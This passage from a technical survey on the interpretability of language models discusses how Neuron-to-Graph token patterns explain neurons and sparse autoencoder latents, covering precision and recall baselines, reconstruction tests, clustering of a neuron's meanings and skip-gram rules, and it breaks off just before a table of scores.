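The result may depend on counting every activation above zero as a firing. To test this, someone could train a ReLU autoencoder, ignore its weak activations, and run N2G again. If the gap disappeared, the two types would have learned equally simple latents, and TopK's advantage would come from removing noisy weak activations. Competition between latents might explain TopK's slightly lower precision. When a latent's pattern is present but $k$ other latents are stronger, the latent is inactive and N2G's prediction counts as a false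 alarm.

Scores are also better in earlier layers, as Gao and colleagues found using autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at once. EleutherAI's results suggest why. EleutherAI took 1,000 random latents from GPT-2's odd-numbered layers, selected those that were active on only a few different tokens, and put each of these tokens among 19 random ones. In the earlier layers, a substantial share of these latents still became active. They therefore respond to the token whatever the context, so N2G can describe them with one-token patterns.

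Latents show the same decline as the neurons in the 2023 test, so neurons' mixed meanings probably don't fully explain it. The limits of token patterns probably matter a lot, since the prose explanations of latents that Paulo and colleagues tested did worst in the first few layers instead.

### Why very dense latents score well

One group of autoencoders, with 2,048 latents and 512 active at once, has high N2G scores on average, although the trend predicts low ones. The average latent in these autoencoders is active on 25% of tokens (512/2,048), and many are active on far more.

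Predicting activity is easy when a latent is nearly always active. Consider a rule that predicts activity on every token. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the latent's density $d$, the share of tokens on which it is active. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{1+d}$$

| Density | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
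| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |

N2G can produce a pattern that matches everything. This happens when the shortened text has only one token and the latent stays active after a padding token replaces it, so the pattern becomes a single wildcard.

The always-active rule, which predicts that a latent is active on every token, contains no information about what the latent represents. One latent that recurs in the GPT-2 small autoencoders becomes more active towards the end of a text and is active on about 40% of tokens. The rule has an F1 of 0.57 for this latent, even though it doesn't mention position. For such a latent, the level of activation is what matters, but precision and recall only measure whether it is active at all.

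Gao and colleagues suspect that dense latents appear because $k$ is approaching 768, the size of the residual stream. At that point, an autoencoder can do well by learning the directions along which the data varies most, much as principal component analysis does. They inspected these latents and found them noticeably less interpretable, so the autoencoder's good N2G score is misleading. They also scored 400 random latents per autoencoder using a language model's explanations. These scores showed few clear trends but did identify the dense region to some extent.

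A simple correction would be to report the always-active rule's F1 next to N2G's. An F1 of 0.70 is impressive for a latent with a density of 0.1%, but barely better than the always-active rule for a latent with a density of 50%.

### Running the model on predicted activations

Gao and colleagues also tested the graphs by using their predictions inside GPT-2 small. The graphs predict the activation of every latent on every token, and the autoencoder's decoder turns these predictions into a reconstructed residual stream. The reconstruction replaces the real residual stream at layer 8, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The researchers then measure the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability.

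This test uses the size of each prediction, so the values in the trie need the right scale. Let $s$ be the value that N2G predicts on a token and $a$ the real activation. The best factor $c$ minimises the average squared error:

$$E[(a - cs)^2] = E[a^2] - 2c\,E[sa] + c^2E[s^2]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$-2E[sa] + 2c\,E[s^2] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

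Gao and colleagues use this factor and estimate it on a separate training set. (They write that it serves to "minimize variance explained", but they must mean the variance left unexplained.)

Here is the calculation for four invented tokens:

| Token | $s$ | $a$ | $sa$ | $s^2$ | Scaled prediction | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
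| False alarm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.44 |
| Miss | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Correctly inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 3 | 5 | | 2.25 | 1.45 |

The factor is 3/5, or 0.6. Scaling makes the false alarm less harmful and happens to improve the hit too. It can't help with the miss, because the prediction there is zero and scaling leaves it at zero.

The squared error combines precision and recall. For example, suppose a latent is active on 10 tokens, always at 5.0, and a graph predicts 5.0 on 12 tokens, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 0.60. Scaling the predictions by 0.5 minimizes the squared error, so each prediction becomes 2.5.

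| | Tokens | Squared error on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 6.25 | 37.5 |
| Misses | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| All | 16 | | 175 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give a total error of 250, so the graph removes 30% of the error. This fraction equals the graph's precision times its recall, as it does whenever the real and predicted activations each have only one nonzero value. By this estimate, the graph for the well-explained latent would remove 54% of the error and the graph for the badly explained one only 0.3%. Dense latents also count for more, because they contribute to the reconstruction on more tokens. Gao and colleagues see this as an advantage over separate precision and recall scores.

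The test is demanding because errors add up across the autoencoder's latents. If 32 latents are active on each token and every graph has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60, the graphs will correctly predict about 19 active latents per token, miss 13, and add 19 that should be inactive. The model then runs on the combined predictions, including all of these errors.

### Better than bigrams

In the reconstruction test, loss was lower for larger and sparser autoencoders. In the best case, GPT-2 small using N2G's predictions did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. But Gao and colleagues add in the ICLR version that N2G leaves most of the autoencoder's reconstruction unexplained.

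Beating bigrams shows that the graphs preserve some useful information, but their context tokens may not be the reason. The intervention is at layer 8, so attention in later layers can still combine information from different tokens. These layers might use more than one preceding word even if each latent's graph were just a list of single tokens. Running the same test with a token lookup for each latent would show how much N2G's longer patterns add.

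The choice of baseline can greatly affect how good a result looks. A common baseline is the model's loss after setting the whole residual stream to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. By that standard, OpenAI's largest autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Yet GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction in place was what Gao and colleagues would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the autoencoder used its real activations rather than predicted ones. A bigram model is also a low baseline, but it is a working language model.

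### Does a better score mean a better autoencoder?

Gao and colleagues compared N2G with other ways of judging an autoencoder. For probe loss, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or whether a person is alive. For ablation sparsity, they removed one latent at a time and measured whether the effect on the model's predictions was concentrated on a few possible tokens or spread over many.

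Increasing the total number of latents generally improved N2G scores, probe loss and ablation sparsity. Increasing the number of active latents, $k$, made N2G scores worse but improved the other two measures, until $k$ got so high that dense latents appeared. Later layers also scored worse on N2G and better on the other two.

| Change | N2G | Probe loss | Ablation sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More latents in total | better | better | better |
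| More latents active at once, below the dense region | worse | better | better |
| Later layer | worse | better | better |

Someone who used N2G alone to choose an autoencoder would pick one from an early layer with few active latents. That autoencoder could work well for finding latents with simple triggers but poorly for finding one that represents a text's language or topic.

N2G can't be the only measure, because an autoencoder could score perfectly on it with latents that contain no information about context. For example, an autoencoder could have one latent for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, with only the current token's latent active. N2G could then explain every latent with a single token, at a precision and recall of 1. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about reconstruction error, noting that an infinitely large autoencoder with one active latent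 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, also shows that gains on indirect measures don't reliably lead to better practical performance. For example, a design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than others on the usual indirect measures but much better at separating features from each other.

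N2G is most informative for comparing autoencoders that have the same number of latents, have a similar number active, and are trained on the same layer. The comparison of TopK with ReLU meets these conditions, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison across different values of $k$. The finding that more latents help is also fairly credible, because the other measures show the same benefit.

A low score is harder to interpret because a latent can have a clear meaning that token patterns can't capture. Gao and colleagues found a GPT-2 latent that is active on text inside quotation marks, especially inside two nested sets. A person can describe it in one sentence, but almost any word can appear between quotation marks, at any distance from the opening one. They also found that most of the GPT-2 small latents they looked at seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. For GPT-4,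 they report that many of the random activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. N2G could give a low score either because the latent has no single clear meaning or because the graph can't capture it, and someone would have to read the activating texts to tell which.

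## Searching, comparing and labelling units with their graphs

Once every neuron in a model has a graph, researchers can search the graphs for a token, compare neurons automatically, or have a language model summarise the stored patterns. Researchers have tested these uses much less than the graphs' predictions.

### Searching for tokens and repetitions

Foote and colleagues let users search the graphs by firing token, context token, or both. Searching the top texts for the same words would be much less useful, because most words in a 1,024-token passage have nothing to do with the neuron.

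A search can also look for a structure instead of a word. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs that contain the same token both as context and as a firing token, and found many neurons that fire on repeated tokens. One of these neurons fires on many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeated sequence such as "ab … ab".

This neuron may contribute to in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. One mechanism behind this ability is the induction head, a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier copy of the current sequence and makes the token that followed it more likely. After "abc … ab", for example, it makes "c" more likely. An MLP processes each token separately, so a neuron in it can respond to a repetition only if attention has already brought in information about the earlier copy. Foote and colleagues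 write that the neuron "appears to be" an in-context learning neuron, but they didn't test whether it affects the model's predictions.

The graph helps suggest that this neuron responds to repeated sequences, but it describes that behaviour poorly because a trie can only list particular repetitions. Augmentation is unlikely to add more repetitions, because replacing one "a" in "ab … ab" gives "cb … ab", which no longer repeats the sequence. A person has to notice what the listed entries have in common. A simple test would be to put a random pair of words, such as "lamp seven", into a text twice and check that the neuron fires only the second time.

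The search also returns graphs unrelated to repetition. For example, a graph with the patterns "very much" and "not very" would match, because "very" is context in the first and the firing token in the second.

Another search found many neurons related to import statements, the lines that load existing code into a program. Two neurons in layer 2 respond to basic import syntax in Go and Python, and one in layer 4 responds to imports of widely used Python packages. Foote and colleagues suggest that a neuron like the one in layer 4 may combine several earlier neurons, each responding to one package. They propose finding such combinations by searching for neurons whose behaviour is a subset of another neuron's. Testing these candidates would still require silencing the earlier neurons and checking whether the later one stops firing.

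### What a count of neurons shows

Garde and colleagues built a public search tool on the graphs of the same six-layer model. They report how many neurons respond to various words:

| Word | Neurons |
|---|---|
| love | 20 |
| happy | 9 |
| hello | 7 |
| sad | 5 |
| hate | 3 |
| morose | 0 |
| hola | 0 |

They attribute the zero for "hola" to training data that was filtered for English, and they say the counts for emotions corroborate benchmarks of emotional intelligence in language models. The counts are weak evidence for both claims. Each graph covers only the words in ten texts and their substitutes, so a rare word like "morose" can easily be missing from all of them. If the model splits "hola" into two tokens, a search for the whole word will find nothing even if a neuron responds to it. The model also has a neuron that fires on Dutch and Swedish phrases, so some non-English text got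 through the filter.

The context in the graphs is more informative than the counts. Eight neurons respond to "apple". From their graphs, Garde and colleagues judged that five are about the company, two are about the fruit, and one is ambiguous. A list of neurons that fire on "apple" would not show these differences.

Prose explanations are easier to search by meaning now than they were in 2023. Neuronpedia lets users search its explanations as well as search by token, so finding units for a known topic is no longer a strong reason to prefer graphs. A better reason is that graphs can be searched for repetitions, which are relations between two positions that a prose explanation would include only if its writer had already noticed them.

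### Neurons with matching graphs

To find similar neurons, Foote and colleagues compared the graphs of all pairs of neurons in the model, about 170 million. For each pair, they measured how much the two graphs' context tokens overlap and how much their firing tokens overlap. Both overlaps were above 90% in 60 pairs. One neuron in layer 1 and one in layer 4 have the same graph.

The paper doesn't say what the overlap is a percentage of, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose graph A has 10 context tokens, graph B has 40, and all 10 of A's tokens are also in B. The overlap is 100% of A but only 25% of B. Garde and colleagues' similarity score uses the larger percentage, so A and B would count as a perfect match. That is useful for finding a neuron whose behaviour is a subset of another's, but not for finding duplicates.

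Foote and colleagues say that the neurons in layers 1 and 4 have "identical behaviour". Matching graphs are not enough to show this, for several reasons:

- Comparing sets of tokens ignores how the tokens combine. A trie with "ran out of" and "fell out with" has the same context tokens and firing tokens as one with "ran out with" and "fell out of", but the two have no pattern in common.
- The drawings leave out wildcards, so two identical drawings can come from tries that require different distances between tokens.
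- The graphs describe only strong activations. Two neurons could match there and respond to different things more weakly.
- A graph describes what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. Each neuron adds its own direction to the residual stream, so one could make a word more likely and the other could make it less likely.

Correlating the two neurons' activations over a few million tokens of ordinary text would test whether they respond alike. Comparing their output weights would show whether they also have similar effects.

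The number 60 could also be too low. Each graph comes from a random half of a neuron's top 20 passages, so two identical neurons could get quite different graphs. To measure this, someone could build two graphs for each neuron, one from each half of its passages, and count how often the two graphs pass the 90% test. If they failed for half of all neurons, the method would probably miss many true duplicates too.

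### Why a model might have duplicates

Foote and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the 60 pairs. One is superposition, in which each feature is spread over several neurons. But neurons in superposition should share one meaning and differ in others, because two neurons with all the same meanings give the model no room for extra features. Superposition fits the pairs only if the neurons' other meanings are missing from the graphs, perhaps because they cause weaker activations.

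The SoLU function in the test model should also discourage duplicates within a layer, because strongly active neurons in the same layer reduce each other's activations. It doesn't do this between layers, so the match between layers 1 and 4 is less surprising than a match within one layer would be. Foote and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 pairs are in the same layer. Discouraging superposition seems to make models perform worse. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that SoLU models without other changes performed like models 30–50% smaller.

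The other explanation is dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that a model doesn't rely too much on any one of them. A model trained this way benefits from a spare copy of an important neuron. Neither N2G paper reports whether the test model's training used dropout. GPT-2's training used a dropout rate of 10%, but the developers of many recent open models don't report using it. Comparing two models that differ only in dropout would show whether it increases the number of matching pairs.

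A simpler possibility for the pair in layers 1 and 4 is that the later neuron reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream and either strengthens or cancels the signal. If so, silencing the neuron in layer 1 should also silence the one in layer 4.

Foote and colleagues hope that comparing graphs will help people remove unwanted behaviour, such as toxic output. If many neurons contribute to the behaviour, silencing one may have little effect, but comparing graphs could find the others. Requiring a 90% match is probably too strict for this. A neuron that responds to both insults and cooking terms would not match one that responds only to insults. Finding the first neuron requires comparing single meanings instead of whole graphs.

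### Separate parts for separate meanings

Graphs might help separate a neuron's different meanings. One graph has unconnected parts for Dutch, English and Swedish phrases, and Foote and colleagues report that a neuron's unrelated behaviours often appear as separate parts of its graph. They add that this needs more experiments.

The number of parts depends on shared tokens, so it is not a reliable count of meanings. The patterns "fast car" and "quick automobile" would form two parts, although they mean the same thing. "River bank" and "savings bank" would form one part, because both end in "bank".

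Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, groups texts by what the neuron reads from them instead of by their tokens. A neuron receives a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, multiplies each one by a weight from its own list $\mathbf{w}$, and adds up the products. Foote keeps the products separate and calls the resulting list a neuron embedding:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{w}$$

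Here $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. An invented neuron with only four inputs shows why this helps:

| Text | $\mathbf{h}$ | $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{e}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | (2, 1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 2, 0) | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| apple pie | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 4, 0) | 5 |

The two texts activate the neuron equally, "river bank" mostly through the first input and "apple pie" mostly through the third. Foote measures the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which gives a distance of 0.94 here. The distance between the original inputs is only 0.29, because both have a large fourth number. The neuron gives that number a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the embeddings.

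Foote then merges the closest texts into clusters, and the closest clusters into larger ones, until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart. He applied this to GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts from the web. For each neuron, he kept the first texts that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, up to 100. Taking the first 100 instead of the top 100 gives more variety. Collecting the activations took a few hours on one graphics card.

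One neuron's texts formed six clusters, two of which were both about numbers of events. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, with nearly 50 times as many texts for the common one. At that ratio, ten randomly chosen texts would usually miss the rare behaviour completely:

$$\left(\frac{50}{51}\right)^{10} \approx 0.82$$

A graph built from those ten texts would probably not include the second meaning. With 100 texts, the chance of missing it falls to 14%. Clustering makes that many texts practical to review, because a person can read a few examples from each cluster.

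Across GPT-2 small, the typical distance within a cluster fell from 0.31 with the original inputs to 0.21 with neuron embeddings, while the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. This doesn't prove that the clusters match real differences in meaning. Foote's evidence for that is a set of examples and his impression that the clusters contain fewer errors. The method also can't find a meaning that only emerges from several neurons together, which he calls a significant limitation.

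Foote suggests clustering the texts before passing them to automated explanation methods. For N2G, this would mean building a separate graph for each cluster. "River bank" and "savings bank" would then each have a graph with its own precision and recall, and researchers could compare neurons one meaning at a time. Foote's website already links each cluster to similar clusters from other neurons, but he reports no test of N2G on clustered texts.

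### Other ways to separate a neuron's meanings

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, cluster the same products for neurons in image models, and then split the neuron itself. Each input's weight goes to the cluster that relies on it most, or is shared if no cluster clearly does. The invented neuron would become two:

| | Weights | River bank | Apple pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | (2, 0.5, 0, 0) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
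| Second part | (0, 0.5, 2, 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Sum | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The parts always add up to the original, so the model's output doesn't change, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it replaces. The same arithmetic works for a language model's MLP neurons, so N2G could in principle build a graph for each part.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron's separate meanings in prose. They take 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sort them into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. They score a description by how often texts written to fit it activate the neuron more than control texts do, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions.

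This comparison favours the method with five descriptions per neuron. Kopf and colleagues also gave each neuron five descriptions of other neurons, and the best of these still scored 0.65. The gap between 0.65 and 0.85 is better evidence that the descriptions are informative. The five real descriptions averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. For sparse autoencoder latents, even the best of five did no better than a competing method with one description.

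Their clusters also come from a separate model that measures how similar the texts are overall. Two texts about cooking may end up in the same cluster even if the neuron responds to a number in one and a comma in the other. Neuron embeddings avoid this problem because they contain only what the neuron uses.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one broad explanation of a neuron, breaks it into simple conditions, and groups these into distinct meanings. A language model then rewrites the explanation of each meaning several times, using the explanation's score on real activations as feedback. This raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. The method found around five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in two smaller models. These counts are estimates, not a fixed property of the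 neurons, because they depend on how finely the method divides an explanation.

The strength of an activation can also help to separate a neuron's meanings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that most of the polysemantic neurons it examined in GPT-2 have different average activations for different concepts, with limited overlap, although some overlap completely. That study did not use graphs, but N2G already stores an activation with every pattern, so sorting the patterns by activation would be an easy way to look for this separation.

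### Labelling latents for reasoning steps

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used N2G on latents that describe a whole step of reasoning, such as one line of a solution to a maths problem. Their encoder converts the problem, the earlier steps and the current step into a single list of latents. A decoder then reconstructs the current step from these latents and the earlier text, so the latents only need to contain what is new in the step.

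Training pushes the sum of the latents' activations towards a chosen target. Yang and colleagues compared three targets for an autoencoder based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (Numina) and programming tasks (OpenCodeInstruct). These are N2G's scores, in per cent:

| Dataset | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
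| GSM8K | 10 | 79.00 | 80.00 | 79.49 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 59.40 | 62.75 | 61.03 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 45.50 | 62.69 | 52.73 |
| Numina | 10 | 74.23 | 72.45 | 73.33 |
| Numina | 5 | 53.25 | 60.96 | 56.84 |
| Numina | 3 | 52.31 | 82.51 | 64.03 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 10 | 70.09 | 83.47 | 76.20 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 5 | 42.19 | 55.10 | 47.79 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 3 | 32.77 | 41.95 | 36.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a low target forces several reasoning concepts into one latent, which then has no simple pattern. The highest target does have the best F1 on every dataset. But on Numina, F1 is higher at a target of 3 than at 5, which this explanation doesn't predict.

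The paper doesn't explain how N2G, which predicts activations on tokens, was adapted to steps. A step-level latent has one value for the whole step, so there is no pivot token. The graph could treat the last token of the step as the pivot, because the encoder produces the latents at the end of its input. Every pattern would then have to end where the step ends. Alternatively, the graph could predict that a latent is active if a pattern matches anywhere in the step. For the step "So the total is 17.", a graph could use "So the total" under the second rule, but under the first it would also have to account for the number and the full stop. The paper also gives no threshold for firing, so the table is hard to interpret without checking the released code.

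The F1 scores are not comparable with those in the N2G papers either, because each one equals the harmonic mean of the precision and recall next to it, not an average of separate F1 scores.

The table also lacks a baseline, which it needs because the latents are active so often. On GSM8K, 29% of them are active on an average step, and the sets active on different steps have a Jaccard similarity (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.67. If two steps each have 100 active latents, this means that they share about 80. Predicting one step's active latents by copying another's would therefore give an F1 of about 0.80, without reading either step. N2G's best score is 0.79. The two figures may come from different samples, so this doesn't show that the graphs are useless, but a high F1 is weak evidence that they work unless it beats this baseline.

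OpenAI's results seem to show the opposite, since N2G generally did better there when fewer latents were active. However, OpenAI fixed the number of active latents, while Yang and colleagues set a target for their total activation. A total of 10 could come from ten latents at 1.0 or a hundred at 0.1. The studies also used different units of text and autoencoders of different sizes. The results may not conflict, because OpenAI's very dense autoencoders, with 25% of latents active, also had high N2G scores. At 29%, the step-level latents are in a similar range, where frequent activity alone can raise F1. Reporting the share of active latents at each target would help to settle this.

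After extracting the patterns, Yang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro label each latent in three to six words, then merged similar labels into categories. For programming tasks, documentation and syntax made up over 45% of the latents. On GSM8K, 40.4% of the latents from a Llama model were labelled as reasoning, compared with about 20% for Qwen.

A short label is easier to read than a list of patterns, but it applies to more text. For example, Gemini might summarise the patterns "so the total" and "the answer is" as "stating the final result", which would also cover "this leaves 17 apples". The graph's precision and recall don't measure the label's accuracy in such cases. A language model could test each label by using it to predict which new steps activate the latent.

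### Co-occurrence graphs

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, also drew a graph for each latent, but not to predict its activations. They studied 2,048 latents from GPT-2 small on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text in several human and programming languages. For each latent, they collected the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its stronger activations. They connected two tokens if they appeared together in a window of text at least three times.

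| | N2G | Co-occurrence graph |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens included | those that affect the activation, and the firing token | those that are common near it |
| Order and distance | fixed by the trie | ignored |
| Evidence | masking and substitution | counting |
| Can predict activations | yes | no |

If "river" and "collapsed" often appear near "bank" when a neuron activates on it, a co-occurrence graph will connect all three words. But a word that comes after "bank" can't have affected the activation there. The graph shows which words surround an activation but not which ones caused it, and it doesn't predict activations, so its precision and recall can't be calculated.

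Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues group latents by their graphs. Their similarity measure compares how strongly the tokens are connected and ignores which words the graphs contain. Two latents with no words in common can therefore be similar, whereas in Foote and colleagues' comparison they would have an overlap of zero.

To judge the groups, they gave each latent a rough label based on whether its tokens are mainly letters, digits or punctuation, with digits usually counting as symbols. They then calculated purity, the share of latents whose label is the most common one in their group:

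| Grouping based on | Purity |
|---|---|
| co-occurrence graphs | 0.760 |
| the latents' output directions | 0.754 |
| counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 |

About 75% of the latents appear to have the symbol label, so putting every latent in one group would give a purity of about 0.754. Grouping by graph improves on that by around 12 latents out of 2,048. Unlike the output directions, the graphs produced one group in which letters were the most common type, but simple token counts separated letters better. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts, but the labels in their test are too coarse to show whether the graphs' connections reveal more about what a latent represents than the counts do.

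## Where exact token patterns fail and what richer rules add

A token graph can describe a unit well only if short sequences of exact tokens make the unit fire. Recent studies suggest that many sparse autoencoder latents meet this condition, although none of them used N2G. For latents that don't meet it, Friedman and colleagues developed rules that allow any distance between two words, or that depend on a word being absent or repeated.

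### How many latents follow short patterns

A simple test is to give a model one token at a time and see which latents activate. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) did this in *Tokenized SAEs* for GPT-2 small, using public autoencoders trained on its residual stream. They put the start-of-text marker before each token so that the token was not in the unusual first position. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

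At layer 8, which OpenAI used for most of its experiments, single tokens activated 76% of the latents. A minority of latents did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm found that these latents had more interesting meanings.

A graph can include a token that activates a latent and still fail to explain that latent. The token is one correct pattern, but the latent may also respond to many other phrases. The 76% is therefore a better estimate of how often N2G could find at least one single-token pattern than of how often its recall would be high.

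Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead had a language model sort latents into surface patterns and concepts. They drew 1,000 latents at random from an autoencoder with 65,536, trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. For each latent, the judge saw ten texts with strong activations, all from different documents, and chose one of three levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
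| No rule | nothing reusable covers six of the ten texts |
| Surface rule | one rule about form, such as a fixed phrase, a name or punctuation, explains at least eight |
| Concept | one shared meaning or function is the best explanation of at least six, and no surface rule is enough |

Only 17.2% of the latents passed as concepts. The other 82.8% include some for which the judge found no rule, so they don't all follow token patterns. Some surface rules would also be hard to store in a trie. For example, "any line of code that ends in a semicolon" describes form but covers an unlimited number of token sequences.

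Written rules do poorly on new tokens. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied latents in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Their inputs were 168,964 tokens of English letters, each placed after two lines of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 5.5 saw 30 tokens that activated a latent and 30 that didn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, it applied the rule to unseen tokens. It found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% reached the required balanced accuracy of at least 0.75.

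This tests short descriptions, and a list of tokens might work when a short description doesn't. For example, the latent that best covers tokens starting with "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". No short rule describes that set well, but a trie could store every token in it. Finding them all would take far more than ten texts.

Latents that seem to represent something abstract can also depend on a few words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens, or short phrases, into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

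That range includes small effects, because Ma and colleagues counted any significant rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations. They also kept the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, an average of 44% of the latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and 26% showed no clear effect. Token patterns are therefore a large part of what many of these latents respond to, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the only part.

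### Why autoencoders learn token patterns

Dooms and Wilhelm blame the training data. Some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder reduces its total error most by reconstructing the common ones. To counter this, they gave the autoencoder a separate table with one stored vector per token. The latents then had to represent only what the table left out, and fewer than 5% of them activated on any single token. The share of latents that suit a token graph therefore depends on both the language model and how the autoencoder was trained.

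Ma and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty can have the same effect. Suppose that a reasoning passage adds 1.0 along one direction for the word "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that vary with the wording. The two parts have the same total squared size:

$$1.0^2 = 100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$$

If the directions are perpendicular, a penalty of $\lambda$ on the total activation shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the "wait" coordinate shrinks to 0.8 and the other 100 become zero, so the autoencoder keeps the cue word and loses everything else about the reasoning. This idealised case leaves out how autoencoders learn their directions.

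Ma and colleagues also measured how much of a latent's total activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens, for every layer of Gemma 3 4B. The share was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Measuring this share is a quick check to run before building a graph. If 30 tokens account for only a fifth of a latent's activation, a graph built from 10 or 16 texts will almost certainly have poor recall. A high share is less informative because it doesn't show what context the latent needs. For example, a latent active only on "then" would have a share of 100%, whether or not it also required an earlier "If".

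### Skip-gram rules

N2G finds patterns by changing texts and measuring the neuron's activation. Friedman and colleagues instead calculate rules from a model's weights. They apply this to attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer; GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones. These attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

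The method needs two autoencoders, one for the input to the attention layer and one for the head's output. The aim is to explain an output latent in terms of input latents, using two scores:

$$\text{value score}(k) = \mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{u} \qquad \text{attention score}(q,k) = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \mathbf{d}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_k$ and $\mathbf{d}_q$ are the directions of two input latents, $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction of the output latent, and the three $W$ matrices are the head's weights. The value score measures how much latent $k$ raises the output latent when the head attends to a token with that latent. The attention score measures how strongly a current token with latent $q$ attends to a token with latent $k$.

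With one input latent per token, each at strength 1, the output latent's activation on the current token is roughly

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_i a_i v_i\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $v_i$ is the value score of token $i$ and $s_i$ is its attention score with the current token.

If the value score and attention score are both high for a pair of input latents $k$ and $q$, the output latent should be active on $q$ whenever $k$ has appeared earlier. This is a skip-gram rule, written "$k$ … $q$". In the first layer, input latents correspond to tokens, so the rules can be written in words. For example, the "If … then" rule has a value score of 0.139 for "If" and an attention score of 0.132 between "then" and "If".

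Most latents need several rules, and any one match is enough to predict activity:

$$\bigvee_{(k,q)} \left( x_t = q \ \wedge\ \exists\, i \le t : x_i = k \right)$$

For example, a latent that is active in texts about cars has rules that combine "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with a later "cruise" or "sober".

Skip-gram rules are looser than a trie in some ways. A trie can require "don't" immediately before "stop", but the skip-gram rule "don't … stop" also matches "I don't think the bus will stop here". A trie can also require several context tokens together, such as "flooded" and "river" before "bank", whereas a skip-gram rule has only one context token. Which works better depends on the unit.

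### Absence rules

An absence rule describes a token that suppresses a latent. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer latent that is active on "com" after "://", as at the end of "http://video.cnbc.com", but not in "http://twitter.com". These are its scores:

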